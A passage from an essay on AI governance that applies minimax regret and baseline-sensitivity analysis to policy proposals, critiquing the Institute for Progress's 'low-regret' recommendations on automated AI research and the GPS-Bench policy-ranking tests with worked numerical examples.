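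Helgeson's own concern is the earlier step of building the table of options and scenarios. Expected value, minimax regret and most other decision rules start from a finished table and provide little guidance on making one. In the delay example, adding option D or the link between compute and algorithms changed the answer under minimax regret. Choosing better probabilities for the original table would not have revealed that either was missing.

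The Bayesian objection is valid for the final choice, since deciding how seriously to take a scenario in which a policy fails means judging how likely that scenario is. It is a weaker objection to searching for such scenarios, because nobody can assign a sensible probability to a future they haven't thought of.

### Attempts in AI policy

Some researchers have proposed using these methods for AI governance. They would build models in which simulated companies, governments and users each follow their own rules, then search tens of thousands of futures for policies that do well on several measures. Their examples, including fairness in AI systems and the risk of human extinction, are rough sketches of how such a model could work.

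The Institute for Progress has a list of 23 recommendations that it calls "low-regret". Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, accept that they can't tell how much the automation of AI research will speed up progress. They note that Anthropic's tests showed a new, faster trend with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's data showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Even full automation might only keep progress on its current path. They therefore looked for policies that meet five criteria:

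- They target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- They slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible.
- They cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely.
- They don't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.
- They don't create a regulator that others are likely to misuse.

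The requirement that a policy have low cost or clear benefits is an informal test of how it performs across baselines. A budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, passes easily because the centre would help officials understand many AI risks whether or not research becomes automated.

But a policy that loses little if the danger never appears can still have a large regret if it does. Suppose preparation has a net loss of 1 unit if research automation turns out to be harmless and a net benefit of 10 if it is dangerous. A strict limit has a net loss of 20 in the harmless case and a net benefit of 100 in the dangerous one. Preparation has a regret of 1 in the harmless case but 90 in the dangerous case, because the limit would have brought 90 units more. The limit's largest regret is only 20, so it ranks first under minimax regret.

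Fist and colleagues could answer that preparation makes a strict limit possible later. Several of their recommendations would develop technology for verifying international agreements, and they want companies to move resources away from research that crosses a danger threshold. In the invented example, preparation ranks first if it lets the government secure more than 80 of the 100 units after the danger becomes clear. Whether preparation can do that depends on the baseline, and Fist and colleagues warn that progress could accelerate quickly and with little notice, which would leave less time to act.

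Some items on the list may also carry more regret than others. Two would make it easier to power and build data centres in the United States. Anyone worried about losing the lead to China would see little to regret in that, but someone who accepts Davidson's "dry tinder" argument would think it adds to the danger. Fist and colleagues say they aren't certain the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, so a fuller test would compare the 23 measures under both views.

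Other tools compare AI policies without estimating what they achieve. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) scores proposals by how much they emphasise goals such as national security, civil rights and safety. A legislator can use the scores to see what a bill is about, but the scores don't measure the bill's effects, so they don't depend on a baseline.

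*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing rankings. Its benchmark uses language models to predict whether a policy will pass, whom it will affect and whether it will help or harm them. An appendix describes an earlier version of the system that also recommended policies. For each of 15 problems, it ranked three candidate measures by multiplying scores for public concern, implementation and reduction of risk. Because the researchers had set these scores by hand, they tested the effect of small errors by adding random noise of up to 0.10 to every score and recalculating the rankings 400 times for each problem. The top choice stayed the same in 98.5% of trials, and in 89.1% when the noise was up to 0.20.

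The test shows that the rankings don't depend on the exact scores. It doesn't test a change of baseline, because random noise moves each score independently, while a different trend can greatly change one policy's score and leave another's alone. Suppose a compute threshold scores 0.6 for public concern, 0.7 for implementation and 0.8 for risk reduction, and a rule based on company spending scores 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5. The products are 0.34 and 0.21. Noise of up to 0.10 in every score would leave the threshold first about 98% of the time. But if algorithms improved so fast that the threshold missed half of the risk it was meant to catch, its score for risk reduction would fall to 0.4 and its product to 0.17. The spending rule would then rank first, and adding noise to the old scores wouldn't have shown why.

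Le and colleagues vary the state of the world elsewhere, but only to estimate whether a policy would be adopted. When AI was a minor political issue, their simulated politicians and voters gave a licence for training frontier models an 8% chance of adoption and a duty to report large training runs an 18% chance. After an AI-related attack on the power grid, both had an 82% chance. The earlier system also multiplied the chance of adoption by effectiveness to find policies that were both achievable and useful. By that measure, the licence would have to be more than 2.25 times as effective as reporting to rank first while AI was a minor issue, but only slightly more effective after the attack. The probabilities are guesses by language models, but they imply that a change in the political baseline could reverse the ranking if the licence is between 1 and 2.25 times as effective as reporting.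 Neither GPS-Bench nor the Institute for Progress's list ranks the same AI policies under several rates of technical progress.
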